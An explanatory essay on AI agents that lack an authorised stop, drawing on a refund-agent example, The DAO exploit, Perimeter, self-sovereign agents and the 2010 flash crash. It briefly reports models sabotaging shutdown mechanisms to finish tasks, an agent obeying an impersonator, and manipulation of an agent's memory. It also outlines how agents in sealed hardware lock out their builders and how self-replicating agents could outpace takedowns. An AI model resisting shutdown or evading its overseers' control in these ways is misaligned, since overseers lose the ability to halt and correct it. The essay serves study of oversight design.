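# AI systems that must keep acting: designs with and without an authorised stop

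## What does it mean for an AI system to have no authorised stop?

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task over several steps, both by producing text and by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a payment service. Most current agents combine a language model, which produces text in response to text, with an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. People use agents for tasks such as writing and running code, managing files and submitting expense claims.

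An AI system that acts on a task needs some rule for when to stop. Usually it can stop when it finishes the task, when it hands the matter back to a person, or when a person interrupts it. Some designs allow it to stop only on completion. Until the task is finished, the system must always take another action towards it, and nobody outside the system has a recognised way to halt it. "Mandatory execution" is a descriptive label for these designs. No established literature uses that name, and related work appears under headings such as interruptibility, human oversight and emergency shutdown.

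The alternative is a design with an authorised stop, which is a way of halting the system that the design treats as legitimate. The design specifies who may use the stop, when they may use it and what happens as a result. One example is *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It adds a switch that lets the end user or the operator turn the AI component off whenever they need to. The product then runs on its other parts or under manual control. CSIRO cites Baidu's autonomous minibus, where a staff member on board can take over by braking.

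### How an agent runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The program first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final response to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The program executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, which ends the turn and returns control to the user.

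The closing message doesn't have to report success; Bolin notes that it may be a follow-up question. The model can therefore stop the run at any step of the ordinary loop by writing plain text instead of calling a tool. A designer who wants mandatory execution has to remove that option. The designer could accept only tool calls as valid output, or answer every plain message with an automatic instruction to continue, and neither change would take much code.

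A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and a single turn may involve hundreds of tool calls, so a long run could fill the window. Codex deals with this by compaction. Once the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues. This is sensible engineering, but it also removes one of the accidental limits on how long an agent keeps going.

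The ordinary program has several names, including "scaffold", but engineers often call it a "harness". United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" for the runtime layer around the model, while Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses it more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates.

The split between model and scaffold matters a great deal for stopping. The legal scholar Perez (2026) gives the example of an email in *The Law of Stop*. When someone asks a model to send an email, the model only emits a request, and the program with access to the account sends the message. The same holds for text about stopping. If a model writes that it has finished, a scaffold that keeps feeding it cases may still get more tool calls from it, and the scaffold can drop the model's request and exit even if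 the model writes that it refuses to halt.

### A refund agent in three versions

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that settles customer refund claims from a queue. For each claim, the model reads the customer's message and the order record, then requests a payment. The scaffold makes the payment, returns the confirmation and loads the next claim.

Version A must carry out every refund in its queue. It may look up an order any number of times, but it must still pay the refund, and the run ends when the queue is empty. If a customer claims £900 on an order that cost £90, version A pays £900. Version B may hold a case on its own judgement, so it can leave the £900 claim unpaid and move on to the next one. Version C may do the same, or it may pass the case to a member of staff, who can stop it.

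Holding a case is a self-halt, an authorised stop that the AI system uses by declining, pausing, quitting or passing the case to a person. The member of staff cancelling the £900 refund is an operator stop, which a person or an outside system uses. Version B has only the self-halt. If its model does not flag a £900 refund on a £90 order, no person or outside system is authorised to stop it.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) presents a theory of how AI agents should decide when to act. In that theory, a sufficiently pressing situation calls for a decision, and the agent then selects a behaviour, which can include waiting, monitoring, deferring or doing nothing as well as acting on the outside world. Whether a claim needs a decision now is therefore a separate question from whether it needs a payment. Version A is peculiar because the arrival of a claim settles both questions.

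Current coding agents are closer to version C. Anthropic's users can interrupt its agent Claude Code at any point, and the company trains its Claude models by rewarding them for pausing in ambiguous situations. In Anthropic's study of how people use the agent, users interrupted it only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while it checked in with them roughly twice as often. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, according to *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's news report on the study. According to the same report, 87 percent of tool calls for simple tasks on Anthropic's public API had some form of human oversight, against 67 percent for complex ones. These are one company's figures for its own products, and software development may not be typical. If the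 pattern holds elsewhere, removing an agent's ability to halt itself would remove the stop that is used most on difficult tasks.

### Where a stop can sit

Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors in those servers, and the power supply. An agent that can halt itself needs a seventh place, the set of actions its designers permit the model to take. For the refund agent, it is enough to distinguish four places.

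| Place | What a stop there does | What may carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's permitted actions | The model returns "hold" or a question in place of a payment request | Requests that the scaffold already has | The agent's developer |
| The scaffold's loop | The program stops querying the model and executing its requests | Another copy of the program on another server | The company that deploys the agent, or its cloud operator |
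| Credentials and tool access | The payment service rejects the agent's key | Retries, or a different tool that reaches the same end | The company that deploys the agent |
| The machine underneath | The server, the processors or the power goes off | Effects on other systems, possibly with no intact log of them | The cloud operator, the data centre or the electricity company |

Perez stresses that each of these halts is partial. The model and the scaffold usually run on different firms' servers, so switching off one can leave the other running. No halt undoes what the agent has already done elsewhere, such as sending messages or making payments.

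Putting a stop in the scaffold or the credentials has one large advantage over putting it in the model, because conventional software controls work there whatever text the model produces. Anthropic lets users set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". CSIRO's pattern includes a built-in guard that lets the AI component run only within predefined conditions. The refund agent's scaffold might refuse any payment above £500 until a named manager approves it. This rule would make version A a different design, since the manager would hold a stop with a condition and a result.

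Without such a rule, people have to improvise a stop. Suppose an engineer notices the £900 payment and revokes the agent's payment key at ten in the morning. Payments stop, but the scaffold of version A has no outcome called "stopped", so it records an error and tries again every minute. At noon a colleague sees a failed connection and issues a new key, and the agent works through the entire backlog. Under this design, the engineer's two-hour stop counts only as an outage, which the colleague fixed.

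### Possibility, entitlement and compliance

The engineer could stop the agent but had no recognised authority to do so. Talk of "kill switches" tends to blur the difference between ability and authority. For any system, there are three separate questions: whether a stop is physically possible, whether anyone (or the system itself) is entitled to use it, and whether the system complies.

Most agents can be stopped even when no one has the authority to stop them, because somebody can still unplug the server. Perez distinguishes technical affordances (what it is possible to interrupt) from interruption authority (who may stop what), and warns that different parties can hold them, so whoever has the legal authority to halt a system may lack the technical means. Both also vary from person to person. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in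 the room is a child with no account. The child has no permissions and the oven has no mechanical button, though an adult with the right permissions might be able to stop it remotely.

Whether execution is mandatory depends on who is entitled to stop it. Version A might run on a laptop and exit cleanly as soon as anyone kills the process, but it would still have no authorised stop, because the design gives nobody the role of stopping it and gives the agent no permitted way to hold a refund. A system of this kind therefore need not show shutdown resistance, which is behaviour by which an AI system prevents or delays its own halting. A system that has an authorised stop can also resist shutdown. Perez cites laboratory experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

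An agent can also comply too readily. Perez recounts a documented case in which a stranger adopted the display name of an agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. The agent handed him its administrative privileges, erased its own files and switched itself off. The stop worked, but the man had no right to use it, which is why an authorised stop needs a named holder. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* has a rule that would cover this case. It requires instructions to come from a party with authority over the agent, and the agent must authenticate that party instead of inferring authority from the message's contents. A phishing message that demands an urgent transfer fails the same test.

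A product's level of autonomy does not establish whether it has an authorised stop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, uses a five-level scale of autonomy. At the highest level, the user is an observer with no means of involvement. Execution need not be mandatory even then, because the company that runs the agent may be authorised to stop it, and the agent may be free to decline a step. The index records emergency-stop and shutdown controls separately, which seems right.

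The usual technical name for a system that people can halt reliably is interruptible. A current definition of interruptibility comes from the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety, whose companion report on agents makes it the eighth of ten principles. Human operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely and at any point, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. (Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) has an older, formal definition for agents that learn from rewards.)

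This definition strictly requires that a halt be possible and that the system comply with it. It gives little detail about who is entitled to order the halt beyond the words "human operators", which leave open who among the shop's staff may halt the refund agent and on what grounds. It also requires reversal, which for the £900 refund means getting the money back from the customer, and the word "safely" adds the idea of a safe state, in which a halted system does no further harm. The definition does not cover a system that halts itself, so version B is not interruptible in this sense, however many doubtful claims it holds. Version C comes close only if the member of staff can also halt refunds that the agent has not passed on.

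## Why would anyone build a system that cannot be stopped?

Version A of the refund agent looks like a mistake, and some designs like it are mistakes, made because nobody thought about how the agent would stop. Other designers leave the stop out on purpose. They may think that halting is more dangerous than carrying on, that a threat or promise only works if nobody can withdraw it, or that an attacker would take control of the stop. Other systems have a working switch that nobody dares to use because too much relies on the system.

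### Loops that send the agent back to work

Coding agents sometimes declare a job finished when it isn't, and the user has to tell them to continue. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for Claude Code, automates that instruction. When the agent tries to end its session, a program called a stop hook intercepts the exit and gives the model the original prompt again. The edited files stay in place, so each round builds on the last. The plugin's page lists 196,527 installs and recommends it for well-defined projects with clear success criteria.

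In Ralph Loop, the user can set a maximum number of rounds (ten in Anthropic's example) and a completion phrase such as "DONE". The loop ends when the model outputs the phrase or reaches the limit, and the user can cancel it at any time. Ralph Loop therefore has an operator stop and isn't mandatory execution, but it greatly limits the model's self-halt. If the model writes that the task is impossible, or that a person should look at something first, the hook sends the original prompt again. Only the completion phrase ends the run early, so a model given an impossible task can't stop by itself before the limit unless it falsely reports that the task is done.

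A developer who copied the technique without the limit and the cancel command would build something close to version A. Developers can also easily do this by accident. Claude Fast, a third-party guide to Claude Code, warns that a stop hook that always blocks the exit creates an infinite loop, because every attempt to finish triggers the hook again. The guide's sample script avoids this with two lines that check whether the hook has already fired.

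The other route to version A is a scaffold that accepts only tool calls. This can also start as a convenience, because a prose reply may crash the program. If no tool means "finish" or "ask a person", the model can't put a case on hold. The developer gets simpler code and an agent that needs less nudging, but pays for any useless rounds and never gets the message that something is wrong. Adding the missing tool would take very little work, so this is the weakest of the five reasons and probably the easiest to fix.

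### When halting is the worse failure

A ventilator that stops leaves a patient without air. An aircraft's flight computer can't pause in flight to wait for an answer. To make some fighters more agile, engineers design them to be so unstable that no pilot could control them without the computer. Designers of such systems avoid any command that would leave nothing in control, and they add backup computers and power supplies so that the system keeps working after a fault, which is called fail-operational design.

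The need for continuity rules out stopping a system when nothing else can take over its work, but it still allows a handover. A pilot can disconnect an autopilot and fly by hand, and a nurse can take a patient off a ventilator and use a hand-pumped bag. The refund agent has no such need for continuity, because a customer can wait until Monday for £90.

Ordinary software acquires some of this persistence anyway. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on what makes AI systems hard to shut down, points out that software engineers regard a single point of failure as a devastating design flaw and plan for somebody pulling out the power supply. This makes their systems more reliable, but anyone who later wants to halt one has to find and switch off every backup.

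### Threats and promises that nobody can withdraw

A threat that would also hurt the person who makes it is hard to believe, because that person would rather not carry it out when the moment comes. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up the freedom to back down can therefore be an advantage in bargaining. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme case, a doomsday machine that would automatically destroy humanity if an enemy attacked and that no one could call off. Kahn rejected the machine because nobody could control it.

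Perimeter, a Soviet command system that went into service in 1985, is the closest thing to such a system that anyone is known to have built. Known in the West as the Dead Hand, it was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike destroyed the entire chain of command. But the Soviet Union kept it secret, which undermined it as a threat. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, takes its title from a line in the film *Dr. Strangelove* saying that the point is lost if you keep the machine secret. According to Gizmodo Australia, Perimeter became widely known only through a 1993 newspaper article by Bruce Blair, after the Soviet Union had fallen.

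Even a secret system can influence the people who know about it. WarfareSims' blog post *Perimeter, again* quotes reporting by Wired magazine in which two Russian sources, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, say Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain has less reason to launch at the first unconfirmed warning. The sources gave this account decades later, and it flatters the system's builders, but the logic is sound.

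Perimeter also had an off position. The National Interest's *Dead Hand*, which draws on the same reporting, describes a system that lay semi-dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis. Once it was running, in Blair's account, rockets would relay the order to fire directly to the missiles, without involving local crews. In 1983, the duty officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was false. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book by Buchanan and Imbrie, notes that the Soviets deployed Perimeter within two years of this incident. Removing crews from the launch sequence makes retaliation more certain, but it also leaves fewer people who might refuse to fire or, like Petrov, recognise a false alarm.

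A system that nobody can stop also makes promises more credible. People may prefer to put money in a fund whose rules nobody can override, because no manager can withhold the payout. This is much of the appeal of smart contracts.

### Smart contracts and the attack on The DAO

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share and update by common rules. A smart contract is a program on that ledger. Every computer in the network runs it and checks the result, so no single operator can change the outcome. No one can change or stop the contract unless its developers built in a way to do so.

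Security is the other argument for immutability. Anyone who steals an administrator's key gains the administrator's powers, so a thief with a "freeze" key could lock up everyone's money and demand a ransom. A government could also order the administrator to block payments to a dissident. Neither can happen if the key doesn't exist. Ethereum Classic's supporters described this ideal in their founding declaration as a blockchain "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". They were responding to a case in which the lack of a stop had nearly ruined the people that immutability was meant to protect.

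The DAO (short for "decentralized autonomous organization") was a crowdfunding scheme that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. Contributors paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens. The scheme came to hold nearly $200 million, according to Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*. In May 2016, Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell, and two colleagues began drafting a public call for a moratorium. One of his objections was that members couldn't withdraw their money without first creating a "child DAO" and then getting through several waiting periods and votes.

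On 17 June an attacker exploited the function that created these child DAOs. Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, traced the error to the order of the function's steps. The function calculated a member's share from their recorded balance, paid it out, and only then set the balance to zero. A payment on Ethereum can trigger code at the receiving address, and the attacker's address held code that called the same function again. The balance hadn't changed yet, so the contract paid the same share again with each call. If the recorded balance entitled the attacker to 100 ether, twenty calls would move 2,000.

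The attacker took 3.6 million ether in a few hours, worth about $53 million and equal to a third of The DAO's funds, according to WithSecure Labs (2016). The developers had known about this type of flaw since at least 12 June, but one of them had written that The DAO was not at risk. According to Daian, they had already fixed the same pattern in a planned update. But the running contract didn't include the update, and nobody had the authority to pause it while they installed the fix.

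A delay saved the money. On the day of the attack, Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2016) told users in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* that the stolen ether sat in a child DAO, from which the attacker couldn't withdraw it for about another 27 days. The awkward exit that Sirer had criticised also trapped the attacker. Buterin described a proposed "soft fork", a change to the network's software that would make the network reject any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or its children. It would have frozen the funds without reversing anything. Meanwhile a group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood tried, as Fortune (2016) put it, to steal the money back, with partial success.

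The argument over what to do lasted weeks. Many people wanted an immediate "hard fork" to change the ledger's contents, but Szilágyi cautioned in *DAO Wars* (2016) that its implications were not yet clear. Some people doubted that there was anything to fix. Five days before the ledger was changed, Wilcke set out the Ethereum Foundation's position in *To fork or not to fork* (2016), which was that the decision could not be made by the foundation "or any other single entity".

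The hard fork came on 20 July, 33 days after the attack. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that it moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the friendly hackers' contracts into a recovery contract, which then repaid token holders. The new software did this through a one-time exception to the rules, without rewinding the ledger, although Fortune called it a rollback. About 85 percent of miners (the operators who add entries to the ledger) accepted the fork. Those who objected could set an option to stay on the old chain, which became Ethereum Classic. Sirer puts its market value today at far less than 1 percent of Ethereum's.

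So people did find a way to intervene in an "unstoppable" program. Unlike an authorised stop, it had no designated user or conditions for use, and the participants had to work out the result under time pressure. The intervention also depended on the size of the loss, because the victims of a small theft could hardly have persuaded a whole network to change its software. In this case, the attacker controlled 5 percent of all ether, and another 10 percent was at risk.

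Buterin's immediate advice was to keep the amount held in each contract below about $10 million until developers had more experience, which limits the damage without adding a stop. Many later contracts added a pause function, which lets the holder of a particular key suspend transfers. This cuts the response time from weeks to minutes, but users have to trust the key-holder, and the key could be stolen. Splitting the key among several people, so that a pause needs a set number of them, reduces the risk of misuse but makes the pause slower.

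### Agents whose keys nobody holds

Some builders of AI agents want a guarantee that no person can interfere with them. Their agents run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't read or alter. The processor can also produce a signed certificate identifying the program running there (remote attestation). If that program generates the agent's passwords and cryptographic keys itself, no person ever sees them.

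The builders of TEE_HEE, an agent with its own Twitter account and Ethereum wallet, wanted to prove that no person was behind its posts, which required locking themselves out. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* explains how they did it. They gave the sealed program an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and replaced the password. It then logged in to Twitter, replaced that password too, and removed every phone number, connected app and open session. After that, the agent posted every 30 minutes, and its builders could neither write posts in its name nor delete any.

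They acknowledged that the experiment could still be ended. The agent ran on one machine, which they could shut off. Seven days after launch, the program would print the account's credentials to a log so that an administrator could recover the account. The agent reached its language model, which ran elsewhere, through OpenRouter, a commercial service that could have cut off access. The certificate covered the agent's accounts, memory and loop, but readers had to trust OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) notes that the guarantees of sealed hardware depend on the integrity of the code inside. The DAO's code also ran exactly as written, and an attacker exploited a flaw in it.

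Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed thirteen people with experience of deploying such agents and analysed ten public talks. The main motive was distrust of human operators. One developer explained that investors trust an agent with its own keys because no person can "dump" the assets, or sell them off at the investors' expense. Another attraction was resistance to censorship. But language models make errors, and outsiders can manipulate them. In the Spore.fun experiment, adversaries flooded an agent's Twitter feed with messages about a token until the agent's memory wrongly recorded that it owned the token. The operator of an ordinary agent could switch it off and correct the record. A kill switch would solve the problem here, but it would restore the human control the design was meant to remove, and Hu and colleagues don't claim to have a way round that.

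In practice, some of these systems can be stopped. Spore.fun's developers added a kill switch, so the server stops running an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. This condition is odd because an agent that does harm while its token gains value will keep running. Another interviewee said that most agents of this kind fail as soon as someone cuts off their data feeds or model access.

An agent that did not depend on any single provider would be harder to stop. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as one that pays for and sustains its own operation without continuing human participation, and describes four levels of progress towards it.

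| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computing power that a sponsor supplies | Ending the process or revoking its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Earn enough to pay its own costs | Shutting down its host or account, whatever its bank balance |
| 3. Replicating | Rent new servers and start copies of itself | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
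| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also rewrite its own code and tactics when platforms act against it | No single party acting alone |

Level 2 begins when expected revenue at least covers operating cost, $\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$, which includes model queries, servers, fees and failed attempts. Level 3 requires copies to appear faster than other parties remove them, $\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$.

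An agent that satisfies the second inequality can still die out while it has few copies. Suppose each copy starts new ones at an average rate of six a month, and providers remove each copy at an average rate of five a month, all independently. In the standard birth-and-death model from probability theory, a line that begins with one copy dies out with probability 5/6. A line that begins with ten copies dies out with probability (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16 percent. Early takedowns are therefore far more effective than late ones, though removing every copy at once would end the line whatever the rates.

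Qu and colleagues suggest a financial reason for a developer to give up control of an agent. Platforms can suspend accounts, restrict access or change their policies, so an agent that depends on no single platform should earn more in the long run. Some people may also release one as an experiment. But a developer who wants the income will probably share a wallet with the agent's copies, and can then stop them from operating or multiplying by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear before fully independent ones.

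They also say that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. Part of their evidence is a 2025 figure showing that agents succeeded on 2.5 percent of freelance projects, which is probably too low for current agents. The components needed to build a self-sovereign agent are becoming easier to get. In March 2026 the firm EigenCloud released a test version of a toolkit for agents that hold funds and pay for their own computing in sealed hardware, according to a trade report by Hisokawa (2026). An agent that runs a freely downloadable model also has no model provider that can cut it off, though it still needs someone's hardware.

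An agent can handle money without any of this. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, derives every agent's keys from a master key that belongs to a human owner, who can freeze any agent at any time. The owner therefore cannot assure strangers that nobody will interfere, but most businesses have never needed to give that assurance.

### When too much relies on the system

A blockchain agent can have a stop that is almost unusable. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees observed that an agent whose logic sits entirely in smart contracts is hard to stop without pausing the entire network. Enough operators acting together could pause the network, but that would also stop everyone else's payments.

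*Can't we just unplug it?* distinguishes two difficulties with shutting down a system that other things rely on. The shutdown causes real damage, which is a reason against it. The damage also falls on particular people, who then have a reason to resist, and it becomes unclear who the "we" in the title refers to. The essay predicts that emotional attachment to AI systems will create as much of this resistance as economic need.

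A system can become impractical to stop without anyone choosing that outcome. Suppose the shop runs version C of its refund agent for two years and lets its refund staff go, which saves money every month. The manager still has the right to halt the agent, but halting it now means that no customer gets a refund, and nobody left at the shop knows how to process one by hand.

Dependence on one system can lead people to stop another that threatens it. So many people relied on Ethereum that they agreed to override The DAO, a contract that endangered it. The decision is harder when the system people rely on is also the one doing the harm. CSIRO's switch deals with this through its fallback, which somebody has to keep in working order. For the shop, that means paying people who can process refunds by hand, even in years when nobody needs them to.

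## How can harm arise when every part works as designed?

Version A of the refund agent can pay £900 on a £90 order even when the model, the scaffold and the payment service all work as designed and nobody is dishonest. Suppose a customer in Hong Kong, whose order cost about 900 Hong Kong dollars, types 900 into the claim form. The form passes on the number without a currency, as its specification requires, and the agent treats it as pounds because the shop keeps its accounts in pounds. The payment service pays the amount requested, and the shop loses £810.

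Emergent harm comes from how parts interact, even when each part meets its own specification, so safety engineers treat safety as a property of the whole system. They can test a valve by itself to see whether it opens on command, but they need to know what is in the pipe to tell whether opening it is safe.

### Accidents as failures of control

Traditional hazard analysis looks for parts that might break. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that this works well for predictable machines. But an AI system can behave exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard, so the paper instead uses STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012).

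STAMP describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller acts on a process and receives feedback about its condition. The controller has a rule for choosing actions and a model of the process, which the feedback updates. It must enforce safety constraints, which are conditions that must always hold. An accident happens when the loop fails to enforce one of these constraints, whether or not any part has broken. For example, a thermostat next to an open window will overheat the room even though the sensor, switch and boiler all work.

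Leveson's analysis method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), uses this model to look for hazards in advance. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), which she wrote with John Thomas, lists four ways a control action can be unsafe.

| Unsafe control action | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give an action that safety requires | Nobody halts the run after the overpayments begin |
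| The controller gives an action that creates a hazard | The agent pays £900 on a £90 order |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays before the warehouse has confirmed the return |
| The action lasts too long or ends too soon | The run continues through forty more wrong claims, or ends with valid claims unpaid |

Mandatory execution builds in the first half of the last row, an action that lasts too long. The handbook reserves that row for actions with a duration, so it doesn't fit a single refund, which is over at once, but it does fit the run as a whole. Version A's run ends only when the queue is empty. If further payments become unsafe partway through, the run will last too long, even if every part works as designed and nothing else goes wrong.

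### Version A, step by step

STPA begins with the losses that people want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the shop, the loss is money, and the hazard is a refund larger than the customer's payment. The safety constraint is therefore that no refund may exceed the price of the order.

Next comes the control structure, which here has two levels. The manager controls the agent by starting the run. The agent controls the shop's payments by requesting refunds, which the scaffold carries out, and it gets back a confirmation from the payment service. Going round these loops with the four unsafe actions in hand shows where the constraint fails:

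- The confirmation contains "paid" for a £900 refund just as it does for a £90 one, so the feedback has no bearing on the constraint.
- The order record shows a price of £90, so the agent does have the information it needs. The model may even write that the claim looks ten times too high.
- The model's only permitted outcome for the claim is a payment, so the correct information changes nothing.
- The manager may see the bank balance falling, but the design gives her a command to start the run and none to halt it.

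If the queue holds forty such claims, the shop loses £32,400. If a member of staff noticed the problem after the third payment and could stop the run, the shop would lose £2,430.

The developer could also make simpler repairs, such as adding a currency field to the form or capping each refund at the price of the order. Either would have prevented this loss, but each blocks only a way of causing harm that somebody has already thought of. A stop also works against harm that nobody foresaw, provided that somebody notices it and the design lets them act.

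Barrett and colleagues study only a simple loop with one controller, and leave systems with several AI agents or no single controller for later. A financial market has no single controller, and a large part of the American stock market failed in this way one afternoon in 2010.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A mutual fund group decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a fall in the market. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The group used a program that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

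*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is an account by staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The timeline below draws on the passages from it quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, and on *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a 2010 speech by Berman, an SEC official.

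| Eastern time | What happened in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| Morning | Buyers have orders waiting for about 100,000 contracts |
| 2:32 p.m. | The selling program starts, with fewer than 50,000 left |
| 2:40 | About 15,000 left; the price begins to fall by more than 5 percent in about five minutes |
| 2:45:28 | About 1,000 left; an automatic safeguard pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
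| 2:51 | The selling program completes its 75,000 contracts |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back where it was before the drop |

A volume target is a reasonable way to sell a large holding, since the program sells more when the market is busy and less when it is quiet. It relies on the assumption that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. But volume counts a contract every time it changes hands. If two trading firms pass the same 100 contracts back and forth ten times, volume rises by 1,000, and the program sells 90 more contracts although no new buyer has arrived. In STAMP's terms, the controller had feedback about volume when what mattered was how many people still wanted to buy. (Language-model agents can also feed on one another's output, as two did in a long loop of replies in Shapira and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026).)

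The staff didn't blame a malfunction, whereas investigators later did in the case of the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. Berman explained that the order changed how other traders' programs behaved, and that these changes took a few minutes to spread. With no limit on price or time, the program finished selling much faster than people might have expected, and buyers couldn't keep up.

Some of the other participants did stop, which made things worse. Many firms had their own rules for pausing in extreme conditions, and they told SEC staff in interviews that they had hit risk limits or doubted that the prices on their screens were real. Each had good reason to withdraw, but together they removed the buyers that everyone else relied on. Berman compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits. Procter & Gamble shares fell by as much as 36 percent. Between 2:40 and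 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

The pause in the futures market worked differently because it applied to everyone at once. The exchange's software triggers it when a cascade of automatic orders would move the E-mini's price by more than 6 index points. For five seconds, traders can enter, change or cancel orders but no trade goes through, and an auction then sets a new opening price. This is a full authorised stop because it has a holder (the exchange), a condition and a defined result. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the market reopened slightly higher and rose by more than 40 points in three minutes.

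CME Group credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. That seems plausible, but the company is praising its own safeguard, and a single event can't show what would have happened without it. The pause covered only futures, and many individual shares kept falling after 2:45, while the E-mini was already recovering. The SEC later approved a trial rule that paused trading in an individual share whenever its price moved 10 percent or more within five minutes.

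### How much did the selling program cause?

The exchange rejected the idea that one customer's order had brought down the market. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the order's 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 percent of the day's volume. The seller accounted for less than 5 percent of sales during the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

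These figures are compatible with the staff's account but don't settle whether it is right, because a seller's share of volume is a poor measure of its effect. Much of the trading in the E-mini came from intermediaries, firms that resell soon after buying and never hold many contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts between 3 and 6 May. The program sold about 35,000 in its first thirteen minutes, so other buyers had to take and keep nearly all of those contracts, and there were fewer and fewer such buyers. The staff also found that the sale produced the largest daily change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year.

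In the second half of the sale, after the pause, the same program sold some 40,000 more contracts under the same rule, and the price went up. This is hard to explain if the program alone was to blame. The program was therefore dangerous only when buyers were scarce, and that shortage had been developing all day as bad economic news came in from Europe. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, similarly concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

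Other researchers have disagreed about the mechanism. The data firm Nanex claimed that the seller only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, which would have put much less pressure on the price. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, they offer what they call suggestive evidence for a different mechanism. Traders called arbitrageurs normally buy where prices are low and resell where they are higher, which connects a large seller to buyers in other markets. Menkveld (2017) explains that when this activity weakens, the seller can reach only the buyers in its own market.

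Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relation between high-frequency traders' holdings and price movements in the E-mini did not change as prices fell. If that is right, these fast automated traders, who are often blamed for the crash, were trading as they did every day. The relation did change for slower market makers, who usually buy when prices fall.

A later criminal case makes the flash crash a less clear example of harm that nobody intended. In April 2015 police in Britain arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader who had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to push prices down. The CFTC's complaint, quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, alleged that his activity on the day of the crash "directly contributed" to it. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such deceptive orders. CME Group (2015) responded to the arrest by repeating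 its view that the futures market had not caused the crash.

The selling program was probably an important cause, but nobody has shown that it would have been enough by itself. Someone at the fund could presumably have cancelled the order by hand, so this wasn't a pure case of mandatory execution. But the program had no condition under which it would hold back, so a person would have had to notice the problem and intervene within thirteen minutes.

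### Drift in a single agent

A single agent can also cause harm through steps that are each acceptable on their own. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent told to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads customers' emails, saves the data to a working file and then sends an email containing raw customer data through an outside service. A checker that looked at one action at a time would probably approve all four.

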